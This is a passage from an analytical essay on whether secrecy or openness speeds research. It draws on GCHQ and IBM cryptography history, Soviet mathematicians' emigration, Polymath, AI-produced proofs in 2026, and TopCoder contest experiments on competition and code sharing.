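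The puzzles were clumsy, but they addressed key sharing as a separate problem, while Diffie had been trying to solve it together with the problem of signing digital messages. One morning in May 1976, Hellman found a much better solution, which was the same as Williamson's second method. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a method based on factoring, now known as RSA after their initials. Cocks's version is a special case of RSA.

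GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from the idea to a working method. The public researchers took one year to reach the key exchange and about two to reach RSA. Openness probably helped, since Diffie and Hellman came into contact with Merkle only because they were mailing out unfinished work. But Cocks told Chalkdust that GCHQ's staff shared half-finished ideas more freely than academics did, because nobody there cared who got the credit. The bigger difference was that only people GCHQ had hired could hear about Ellis's question and work on it, and Cocks, who answered it, did not arrive until 1973. Luck also played a large part. Donald Knuth, another Stanford computer scientist, had already suggested multiplying primes to Diffie and Hellman, but they did not see how to build a system on it.

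### What each side did with the idea

GCHQ shared the methods with its allies and studied how to use them, but didn't put them into service at the time. Cocks thinks the agency was right to judge them too demanding for 1970s hardware. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce a 1,600-bit key. He also wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove that his method was secure.

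The agency was also worried about impostors, since anyone can encrypt a message with a public key. Diffie's solution was the digital signature. The owner of a key pair transforms a message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check who did it. By Cocks's account, Ellis learned of this solution from Diffie and Hellman's first paper in 1976, so within three years of Cocks's note, the secret researchers were learning from the public ones. Schneier (1998) argued in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ never understood the significance of what it had. He was right about signatures but wrong to say that the agency had not seen its discovery as a solution to the problem of managing keys, since Ellis's own account begins with that problem.

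Over the next decade, researchers in a growing public field built on these methods. Merkle and Hellman published a system based on a different mathematical problem, choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. GCHQ had not thought of it, and Shamir broke it in 1982. In 1984 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a system with a proof that breaking it was as hard as solving a well-studied mathematical problem, the kind of assurance Williamson had lacked. In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed doing the key exchange with points on elliptic curves, which gives the same security with much shorter keys. Commercial products appeared at about the same time.

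The growth was uneven, though. Diffie wrote in 1988 that the systems that still looked practical and secure were all closely related, and that the search for different ones had had little success. So a decade of work by many more people produced better proofs, shorter keys, successful attacks and real products, but very few new basic methods. Adoption also depended on cheaper computing. Hellman (2002), introducing a reprint of *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography*, recalled expecting strong commercial demand within five to ten years, but it took about twice as long. If GCHQ had published in 1973, theory would have advanced sooner, but products might not have appeared any earlier.

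### Differential cryptanalysis

The second case concerns a way of breaking codes. In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to protect the messages sent by its cash machines. IBM developed a cipher with some advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and in 1977 it became a national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES uses a 56-bit key to scramble each 64-bit block of a message in 16 rounds. In each round, it combines part of the block with part of the key and feeds the result through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes. IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them, and many people suspected that the tables contained a hidden weakness.

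Differential cryptanalysis works on pairs of messages. An S-box receives message bits combined with key bits by an operation called XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. When two messages are encrypted with the same key, the key bits cancel out in the XOR of their two S-box inputs, so an attacker who doesn't know the key still knows exactly how the inputs differ.

The S-boxes then turn some input differences into certain output differences unusually often. For one input difference to the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible input pairs give the same output difference, whereas an even spread would give 2. The attacker picks a starting difference, finds its most likely route through the rounds, and has the target machine encrypt a very large number of message pairs with that difference. Pairs that follow the route give information about the key bits, and the correct key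 eventually stands out.

*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) introduced the method under this name. Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in less than two minutes, and they could break versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. The full 16-round version narrowly resisted the attack. DES was surprisingly well protected against the method. With randomly chosen S-boxes it was very easy to break, and changing even a single entry in one S-box could weaken it.

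Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained why. Don Coppersmith had been one of the designers at IBM, where the team knew the technique by 1974 and called it the "T attack". They chose the S-boxes to resist it. For any given input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 possible input pairs could produce the same output difference, and other rules forced any likely route to pass through many S-boxes. The best remaining route has about a 1 in 234 chance of surviving each two rounds. Biham and Shamir later published an improved version of the attack that needs the route to hold for twelve rounds, so the chance is 1 in 234^6, or about 1 in 160 trillion. That matches their estimate of the number of messages needed, which is far too many to be practical. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing the design rules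 would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

IBM and the NSA therefore benefited more from their secret than GCHQ did, because it protected a cipher that banks and businesses used for years. But the secrecy harmed other designers. In the 1980s, engineers at the Japanese company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL, which they described as better than DES in several respects. Bert den Boer broke its four-round version in 1988 with an early form of the technique, which IBM had known about for more than a decade. Biham and Shamir then broke the eight-round version that replaced it, using fewer than 2,000 encrypted messages.

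After differential cryptanalysis became public, researchers soon went beyond what IBM had used. By 1994 Mitsuru Matsui had developed a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs about a tenth as much text and doesn't require the attacker to choose the messages. As far as Coppersmith could remember, IBM's design criteria did not include the rule that would have protected best against it.

### How long the leads lasted

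| Result | Secret side | Public side | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974; Diffie, May 1975 | About 5 years |
| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Key exchange with powers | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Hellman, May 1976 | About 1½ years |
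| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years |

GCHQ did not disclose its work until December 1997, when its factoring method had been public for more than twenty years. Its lead shrank with each result, and it was behind on signatures. Its 18-month lead on the key exchange is the least certain, because Williamson wrote the method up only in August 1976, three months after Hellman had found it, and the 1974 date comes from his colleagues' later accounts. The other GCHQ dates are more certain. Some readers had doubts because the agency first released retyped copies, but scans of Ellis's and Cocks's originals match them closely, according to a discussion on Cryptography Stack Exchange.

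The much longer lead in differential cryptanalysis is harder to explain. Public researchers had written extensively about DES since 1977, but after thirteen years their best attack on the full cipher only halved the work of trying every key. They may have missed differential cryptanalysis partly because they were studying a cipher that its designers had hardened against it. The first public break came against FEAL, which had no such protection. There were also few academic cryptographers in the 1970s. When Hellman entered the field, most of his colleagues told him it was crazy to compete with the NSA's enormous budget.

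Repeated discovery of this kind suggests that the field was ready for these ideas, and that losing any one researcher would have delayed them by only a few years. Diffie and Merkle reached the idea of public-key cryptography within a year of each other without any contact. Cocks's slides describe a later example. In 1984 Shamir asked for a system in which a person's name or address could serve as the public key. Cocks proposed one in 1998 and published it in 2001, the year Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published a different one. Such duplication lowers λ, but these researchers could not see each other's work, so it is weak evidence about λ in a group that shares its results.

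The table is also a small, biased sample of only two episodes. Ellis explained that cryptographers normally reveal their secrets only once secrecy clearly has no further benefit. This tends to happen after someone else has published the same result, so the table omits secrets that outsiders haven't rediscovered. Schneier noted in 1998 that no outsider knew whether the NSA had also found public-key cryptography by itself. The typical lead from secrecy could therefore be longer than these dates suggest. The table also omits most results that agencies tried and failed to find, so it probably undercounts the public side's advantages.

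## Mathematics: the Soviet influx, open collaboration and the AI proofs of 2026

The Cold War separated two communities of mathematicians, each with thousands of members, whereas only a few people worked on secret cryptography. The separation ended abruptly around 1990, and economists could measure the effects because mathematicians publish most of what they find.

Soviet mathematicians needed special permission to publish abroad, and the authorities opened their letters. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, trace much of the isolation to 1936, when a press campaign accused Nikolai Luzin of saving his best results for foreign journals. From then on his colleagues published almost entirely in Russian. Soviet and American mathematicians came to focus on different subjects. In the late 1980s, the ratio of Soviet to American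 papers was 1.4 in integral equations but only 0.06 in statistics.

The best-known duplicated result is about algorithms. In 1971 Stephen Cook, at the University of Toronto, proved that a fast method for SAT, the problem that SAT solvers work on, would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Leonid Levin proved essentially the same thing in Moscow and published it in Russian in 1973. Computer scientists call problems with this property NP-complete and now credit both men with the result. The duplicated effort wasn't all wasted, since Levin's paper also described a universal search method that Cook's lacked.

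Translation was not enough to make Soviet research known in America. American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, yet in January 1962 NASA announced the discovery of a radiation belt that Soviet rockets had found in 1959 and that translated journals had already described. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help before a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. After 1990, the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. The share going to Soviet papers from before 1990 also rose, to 40% above its earlier trend. Many of those papers had been available for years, so their citations probably rose because Americans could now talk to people who knew them.

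### What the arrivals did to output

Borjas and Doran counted 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, 336 of them to the United States, where 29,392 mathematicians were already active. Between 1992 and 2008 the arrivals averaged 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans. They came to write about 12% of the papers published in the United States in the ten fields where Soviet work had been most dominant, but less than 4% in the ten most American fields.

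Borjas and Doran used this unevenness to estimate the effect. The American Mathematical Society sorts every paper into one of 63 fields, so for each American they could calculate the correlation between that person's mix of fields and the Soviet mix before 1990. They then fitted this equation:

papers in a year = personal level + year effect + career stage + γ × overlap × (1 from 1992 on, 0 before)

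The personal level accounts for ability, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected all mathematicians equally. γ is how much more output changed after 1992 for people whose work resembled Soviet work than for people whose work did not.

They estimated γ at −0.13. Someone with complete overlap therefore published 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than someone with none, which is a third of the average American's output. But hardly anyone was at either extreme. The average thesis adviser in their data had an overlap of 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers over the 17 years.

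The losses were clearer among the quarter of American mathematicians whose work was most similar to Soviet research. After 1992 they wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers that reached the top 10% by citations. Those who coauthored papers with an émigré avoided the decline but did not gain. Complete overlap with Soviet research also raised the yearly chance that a mathematician stopped publishing by about 50%, with most of the effect among those in the first ten years of their careers.

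To estimate total output, Borjas and Doran fitted career patterns to the years before 1992 and projected them to 1999.

| Group | Expected papers a year, 1992–1999 | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, most exposed quarter | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans, middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans, least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | none | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

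They concluded that the émigrés had filled a gap left by Americans and had not greatly enlarged the total. That is a fair reading, but the forecast isn't precise enough to rule out a small gain. Its margin of error, at two standard errors, is about 380 papers a year, roughly the émigrés' entire output. It does rule out the simplest alternative for the 1990s, that the émigrés' papers came on top of everything Americans would have written anyway, which would have meant about 9,850 papers. A second method, covering 1992 to 2008, found an American shortfall of only 149 papers a year, which is within the margin of error. The least exposed quarter also exceeded its forecast by 39%. Soviet ideas can't easily explain that, since only 5% of the references in the most American fields went to Soviet-dominated ones. The forecasts may just be rough.

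### Fixed jobs and fixed pages

The number of research posts hardly changed when the émigrés arrived. Full-time faculty in departments that award doctorates rose from 6,008 in 1990–91 to 6,147 in 1994–95, but fell from 3,740 to 3,613 in the strongest 82 departments. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help place Soviet mathematicians, and all 54 refused. Because there were few new posts, a department that hired an émigré usually did so instead of hiring another mathematician, who often went to a university with more teaching or to Wall Street.

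Journals have a similar limit. A journal with room for 60 papers a year prints 60, however many good ones it receives, so the number of papers can't rise much even if mathematicians are proving more. Borjas and Doran checked both kinds of competition by repeating their estimate in 26 countries. Exposed mathematicians lost more in countries that took in more émigrés relative to the size of their mathematical communities, and in countries whose mathematicians competed for space in international journals. These two factors accounted for about 80% of the variation among the ten largest countries, though that is a small sample.

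This limits what we can learn from the episode about adding researchers. In terms of the growth model, research effort R barely rose, because a small number of very able people took posts that others would have held. The result therefore does not estimate λ, and it is a poor guide to fields where the budget grows with the number of researchers. The year effect also absorbs any benefit that reached all mathematicians equally, which could include the benefit of some of the most important ideas.

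Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, used the same event and found that, after 1990, teams grew more in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians were strongest. They attribute this to the "knowledge burden", the idea that when there is more to learn before anyone can contribute, each person masters a smaller part of it and needs collaborators who know the rest. The same growth occurred outside the United States and did not depend on how many Soviet scholars lived nearby, so it probably came from the ideas and not from competition for jobs. An earlier version, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), also reported that citations to Soviet work rose more among researchers in these subfields than among others.

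The two findings are compatible. New knowledge can be valuable and still raise the number of people needed for each paper, which is one way that ideas get harder to find. Larger teams don't explain the losses that Borjas and Doran found. Borjas and Doran gave every co-author full credit for a paper, so larger teams would have raised the paper counts. If they had divided the credit, the American losses would probably look larger.

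### Polymath

Soviet and American mathematicians began by exchanging finished work. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, tried sharing unfinished work. He proposed a problem on his blog and invited anyone to help solve it in the comments. He asked contributors to post small ideas as they had them, including ones that might be wrong, instead of working alone for weeks. The project, named Polymath, was a nearly pure example of intermediate disclosure.

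The problem was the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about noughts and crosses on a three-by-three board extended to a cube and then to higher dimensions. Once there are enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed share of the cells, even 1%, must complete a line somewhere. A 1991 proof relied on advanced tools from other branches of mathematics, and Gowers wanted an elementary one. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* reports that he announced a solution within six weeks. Writing the paper took until October, partly because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments.

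The crowd was smaller than Gowers had hoped. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who hosted the project's wiki, counted 23 people who had made notable mathematical contributions in the first seven weeks. According to Scientific American, six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) found in *The Polymath Project* that a small percentage of users wrote most of the content, but almost everyone contributed something influential. So the project probably gained from occasional remarks by people who would never have joined a formal team, even though its core was about the size of a large research group.

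Later projects had mixed results. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 70 million of each other. The eighth Polymath project refined his techniques and lowered that bound to 4,680, according to ThatsMaths' *Massive Collaboration in Maths* (2019). Then James Maynard, also working alone, found a different method that lowered it to 600. The project combined the two approaches and reached 246. The group was very good at improving existing methods, but both methods came from individuals outside it, much as Stockfish's neural network came from shogi.

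The fifth project did not solve its problem, which asked whether every infinite list of +1s and −1s must contain evenly spaced terms with sums of unlimited size. But Terence Tao used its partial results five years later, when he proved in 2015 that the answer is yes, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Doing maths on the internet*. The twelfth project worked on a conjecture by Gian-Carlo Rota about vector spaces and did not settle it. By 2019 there had been 15 formal projects after the first. Nobody set comparable groups to work on the same problems in private, so we can't tell from these projects how much the openness helped.

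### Faster algorithms from AI systems

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems improved some of the most heavily studied algorithms in computer science. One of these computes the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. The standard method, from 1965, takes about n log n operations for n samples. On 6 October OpenAI released a method that takes about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999 operations, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes it. This showed that n log n was not the limit, but nobody will use the method in practice, because for a billion samples it saves roughly one operation in three trillion, before allowing for any extra overhead.

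Seven weeks later OpenAI settled the question for procedures in which every step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the fewest steps possible grow roughly as n × √(log n), ignoring a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of log n. For a billion samples, this lowers the factor multiplying n from about 30 to about 5.5, again ignoring overhead. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the result.

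The October release also included a method for multiplying whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a fast method and conjectured that n log n was the best possible. For more than three decades, according to Communications of the ACM, no one found anything significantly faster. Harvey and van der Hoeven reached the conjectured limit in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, half a century after the conjecture. Their method turns multiplication into a collection of Fourier transforms, so it isn't surprising that the two AI results appeared together.

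The third problem is the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Cristian, in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*, traces it back to Otakar Borůvka's algorithm of 1926. By 1995 researchers had a randomized method whose average running time was proportional to the number of links. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came within a tiny factor of that with a method that didn't use randomness. The factor is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed this factor. They credited all the main ideas to OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the proof.

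### How much effort the proofs took

The October release is unusual because OpenAI reported how many problems the model had attempted. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 families of related results. Most of the results followed one fixed procedure and took about three hours of computation each on average, at the level of the ChatGPT Pro service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The Fourier transform result may have taken more or less time, since OpenAI didn't give a figure for each problem.

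The success rate was therefore around 9%, on problems that had often been open for decades. If the failures took as long as the successes, the whole run used about 12,000 hours, or six years of one person's working time. (An hour of a model's time is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, and the total leaves out the cost of training the model.)

A much larger effort had come a month earlier. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. The rumour contained no mathematics, but it prompted them to run a new internal model on the remaining problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, at a cost of "millions of dollars", proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can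 break down in finite time. OpenAI announced the proof a week after starting.

Since the October agents mostly worked on separate problems, they could hardly duplicate one another. Twice as many agents on twice as many problems of the same difficulty should produce about twice as many results, until good problems run out. Ten thousand agents on one proof have to divide it up and share what they find, and OpenAI's figures don't show how much of their work overlapped. (Experiments on teams of agents come later.)

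Duplication between groups is easier to see. Later in October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing assumption that solving the worst cases of SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic published a similar result a few hours later, according to Port, in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*. Two other groups submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours apart. Members of both had attended a meeting where someone raised the problem, and both used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, according to the Bengali magazine Bigganchinta, in *Two AIs solve the same open problem, three hours apart*. One researcher let four agents work for two hours at a time, then checked their progress and gave new instructions. The other group used a system in which models propose proofs and then criticise them. When a proof takes hours,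 many people can start on a newly announced problem before anyone has published a solution.

Sharing can still speed up progress when people build on each other's results. In 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the value of the 8,000th "busy beaver" number can't be proved in standard set theory. Each busy beaver number is the longest that a program of a given size can run before stopping. By early October 2026 others had extended the result down to the 393rd number. Within about two weeks, people using AI lowered that to the 335th and then the 230th, with other improvements along the way.

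The October proofs were harder to build on. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent weeks on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. She called it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Anthropic, by contrast, paid two human experts to write up and announce a digested version of two comparable results, for which its model had supplied the crucial idea. These were faster solutions to two classic problems, finding three numbers that sum to zero and finding shortest paths.

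### Volume, quality or neglected questions

One possible explanation for these results, which has some support, is that AI systems tried questions that people had dropped. OpenAI described the problems its model solved in August as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). In November, a proof about matrix multiplication included, as an intermediate step, a new lower bound on the size of the circuits needed to check a list for duplicates. Ryan Williams of MIT told reporters that this had been "almost a black hole for research from the early 1970s", according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Few people work on a question like that because so many have failed, and an AI company loses far less from a three-hour attempt than a young academic loses from a failed year.

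But neglect can't be the full explanation, because many capable people wanted these answers. Moshkovitz had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that one of the August results concerned a question he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student, which led to some of his proudest work. The Fourier transform is among the most widely used algorithms in the world.

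Part of the total comes from the number of attempts. A mathematician might attempt a few dozen serious problems in a career, while 4,000 attempts produce hundreds of results even at a 9% success rate. But volume doesn't explain why any single attempt succeeded, and people had already spent far more than three hours on most of these problems.

That leaves the quality of each attempt, which looks like the most important factor. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI's ten results in August cost roughly $2,000 in total. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. At about $200 a result, money was hardly the obstacle to more attempts. Two months later a stronger model solved hundreds of problems, mostly in one attempt each. The comparison is loose because OpenAI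 chose different problems each time.

Even the stronger model left the hardest questions open. The October release did not include P versus NP, which asks whether the NP-complete problems have fast solutions, and Aaronson doubted that this was for lack of trying. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used far more agents and got its proof, but one success doesn't show whether a hundred agents would have been enough.

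## TopCoder: experiments on the number of competitors and on disclosure

Programming contests at TopCoder come much closer to experiments than the earlier cases, none of which was set up for study. In TopCoder's regular contests, chance largely determined how many people competed in each group, and in one longer contest, researchers decided who could see whose code.

The company TopCoder, founded in 2001, produces software for its clients by holding contests. About once a week it also held a short "algorithm" contest, which kept its members interested and measured their skill. Several hundred programmers logged in at once, and TopCoder split them into virtual rooms of at most 20. Everyone in a division got the same three problems and had 75 minutes to solve them. Each problem was typically worth 250, 500 or 1,000 points, and its value started to fall when a programmer opened it, so faster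 solutions earned more. A program then ran every entry on hundreds of test cases, and entries that failed scored nothing. TopCoder ranked programmers within their room. The winners got public recognition and, in a minority of contests, cash.

These contests give unusually clean evidence because several rooms of different sizes worked on the same problem at the same time, so comparing them controls for the problem's difficulty. The size of a room also had little to do with the people in it. TopCoder opened as few rooms as would hold everyone, so 100 people filled five rooms of 20, while 101 people needed six rooms of about 17. Room sizes varied further because some people registered but didn't show up. From 2004, the company assigned people to rooms at random. It also kept the score of every entry, including failures, and rated each programmer's skill from earlier results with a system like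 the one used in chess.

### The best of many attempts

Adding competitors to a contest has two opposing effects. Each extra competitor gives the others a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to work hard, but also makes it more likely that the organiser gets the one excellent entry it needs. Because of the first effect, economists who study contests have mostly advised organisers to keep them small, and some models put the ideal number of competitors at two. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, use the second effect to explain why organisers often let everyone enter. Netflix's million-dollar prize for a better way to recommend films, for example, drew 5,169 individuals and teams.

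The size of this second effect is easy to calculate if the quality of each entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution.

| Independent attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 6.4 |

There is no simple exact formula for these numbers. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper limit of √(2 ln N) standard deviations for N attempts, which is far too high for small N but shows how slowly the expected best grows. Going from 1 attempt to 10 adds about 1.5 standard deviations, going from 10 to 100 adds about 1.0, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.7.

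How much a standard deviation is worth depends on the problem. If the entries are programs and one standard deviation is a factor of two in speed, going from 10 attempts to 100 makes the best program about twice as fast. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the same increase makes it about nine times as fast. Extra searchers therefore help most on problems where attempts differ widely, and very little where everyone does about equally well.

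The table also implies values for the parallelisation exponent λ if we assume that a field works in rounds. In each round, everyone tries one change to the current best algorithm, a typical change gains nothing, and the best result becomes the starting point for the next round. Progress per round is then proportional to the numbers in the table. A hundred searchers progress 1.6 times as fast as ten, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.2, and a thousand progress 1.3 times as fast as a hundred, a λ of about 0.1. Both are below the 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish. This makes sense because Stockfish's developers can keep every patch that helps, while a contest organiser uses only the winning entry.

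The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If half of the variance in quality comes from something all the searchers share, such as the same training or the same mistaken assumption, the expected best of 100 falls from 2.5 standard deviations to about 1.8, the same as for 16 independent attempts. This matters when someone runs many copies of one AI model separately and keeps the best result (best@k).

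Finally, an organiser can pick out the best entry only if the scores are accurate, as TopCoder's are. If the correlation between an entry's score and its true quality is only 0.5, the top-scoring of 100 entries will on average be 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical one, which is worse than the best of ten entries with perfect scoring.

### Adding people to a room

Boudreau and his co-authors analysed 645 problems that TopCoder set between 2001 and 2007 for its upper division of more skilled programmers. They counted each room's work on each problem as one contest, for a total of 9,661. They estimated how scores changed with the number of people in the room, comparing only rooms that had worked on the same problem and adjusting for competitors' skill.

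Each extra competitor lowered the average score by 4.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7. The average was 283, so going from 15 people to 20 lowered it by about 8%. Scores fell across the whole range, and the 90th percentile fell most, by 9.4 points per extra competitor. But the best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the larger rooms had more chances at a good entry, and this made up for their members' weaker effort.

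The effect was about the same in contests without cash prizes, where each extra competitor lowered the average score by 5.7 points. Programmers on TopCoder care about their public ratings, which firms such as Google and Microsoft have used in hiring. Since everyone had the same 75 minutes, the lower scores must come from less concentration or less willingness to take on hard problems, rather than from fewer hours of work.

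More competitors helped only on some problems. TopCoder's designers labelled each problem with one or more of 16 categories, such as geometry, sorting or graph theory. About half of the problems belonged to a single category, and a standard method usually solved them. In one of these, competitors had to calculate how far a stack of overlapping playing cards could reach over the edge of a table. The solution needed only a well-known mathematical series, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. In another problem, competitors had to combine geometry, graph theory and other mathematics to find the chance that a three-person basketball team would score. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 passed the tests.

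| Change in score for each extra competitor | Average score | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in one category | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems combining several categories | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Boudreau and colleagues concluded that organisers should open a contest to everyone only when the problem is highly uncertain, meaning that nobody knows in advance which approach will work or who will win. The contrast between the two kinds of problem is fairly well supported, but the 2.2-point gain is not. If we treat the two kinds as separate samples, the published standard errors imply that the gain is uncertain by about 1.9 points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero. A safer reading is that extra competitors worsened the best result on routine problems but not on unusual ones.

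The test was also limited in scale, with 15 to 20 people in 99% of the rooms. Under a normal distribution, going from 15 draws to 20 raises the expected best by only 0.13 standard deviations. Boudreau and his co-authors found a similar drop in average scores when they added data from special contests with a wider range of room sizes, but they did not compare 20 competitors with 2,000. The problems were much smaller than most research problems, and professional designers had made sure that each one had a checkable answer.

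### Who responds well to rivals

Programmers can react to competition in opposite ways, which an average does not show. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) examined individual programmers in 755 contests with cash prizes between 2005 and 2007, when TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random. It started from a standard economic model in which each competitor chooses the quality of their entry. Better entries take more effort, but skilled people need less effort for the same quality.

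In the model, the effect of an extra rival depends on a competitor's skill. The weakest competitors have almost no chance of winning anyway, so they have no reason to change their effort. Those in the middle compete closely with many others of similar skill, and the newcomer is likely to be another. Their chance of a prize falls, so they reduce their effort. The strongest can usually win without trying very hard, but a larger field makes it a little more likely that someone will catch up. They have enough to gain from winning that they work harder to stay ahead.

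The 2,775 programmers behaved this way. When a room grew from 17 to 19 people, the scores of the least skilled did not change measurably, those of intermediate skill scored lower, and only about the top 5% scored higher. This agrees with the fall in the average that the 2011 study found, because most programmers are in the skill range where scores fell.

Boudreau and colleagues then fitted the economic model to the data. It explained about a third of the variation in scores, as much as a flexible curve with no theory behind it. In the fitted model, places down to tenth carried some reward, although only the top two received cash, and even people with no prospect of a prize made some effort. This is more evidence that programmers cared about their rank as well as the money.

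In simulations with the fitted model, going from 14 people in a room to 25 lowered the average score by 41 points and raised the maximum by 386. Larger rooms also mean fewer rooms and fewer prizes. If the organiser put the savings into bigger prizes, the average rose by 113 points and the maximum by 1,096. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2011 study, in which extra people left the best score in a room unchanged. The likely reason is that the simulated maximum is the score the model predicts for a programmer of the very highest skill, and most rooms had no such programmer. The simulation also covers rooms larger than any in the data.

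These results give a reason besides duplication for λ to be below 1 in the growth model. When research effort R is a count of people, and people work less hard as rivals arrive, doubling the count less than doubles the work. The best result may be only slightly worse, though, if most of the people who cut back would not have made the breakthrough.

### Showing rivals the code

In those short contests, nobody could copy a rival's solution while still writing their own. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) made such copying possible in a two-week contest, described in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. It is still one of the few direct comparisons of intermediate and final disclosure on the same algorithmic problem.

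The problem came from Harvard Medical School. The human body makes certain immune-system genes by joining segments from several sets, and biologists want to know which segments formed a given sequence. Contestants had to write a program that identified the segments for 100,000 sequences on an ordinary computer. TopCoder's system scored each submission on a combination of accuracy and speed. Contestants could submit as often as they liked, and could learn a program's score only by submitting it.

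The contest attracted 733 people from 69 countries, about half of them students. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by skill rating, divided the ranking into consecutive trios, and randomly assigned the members of each trio to three groups. Participants did not know that the other groups had different rules.

Under final disclosure, contestants worked alone and could not see each other's code until the end, though they could see each other's scores because TopCoder insisted on a live ranking. Under intermediate disclosure, every submission went onto a list with its score, and anyone in the group could open the code and reuse it. The mixed group worked under final disclosure for the first week and intermediate disclosure for the second, when the first week's code also became visible.

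| | Final disclosure | Mixed | Intermediate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a solution | 46 (19%) | 43 (18%) | 33 (14%) |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile score | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Sharing reduced effort. Fewer people entered under intermediate disclosure, and those who did submitted about three solutions each, compared with seven under final disclosure. In a survey that 60% of contestants answered, those under intermediate disclosure reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 under final disclosure. Boudreau and Lakhani call this the trade-off between incentives and reuse. People who know that rivals can take their ideas have less reason to develop them, but more people can use the ideas that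 do appear.

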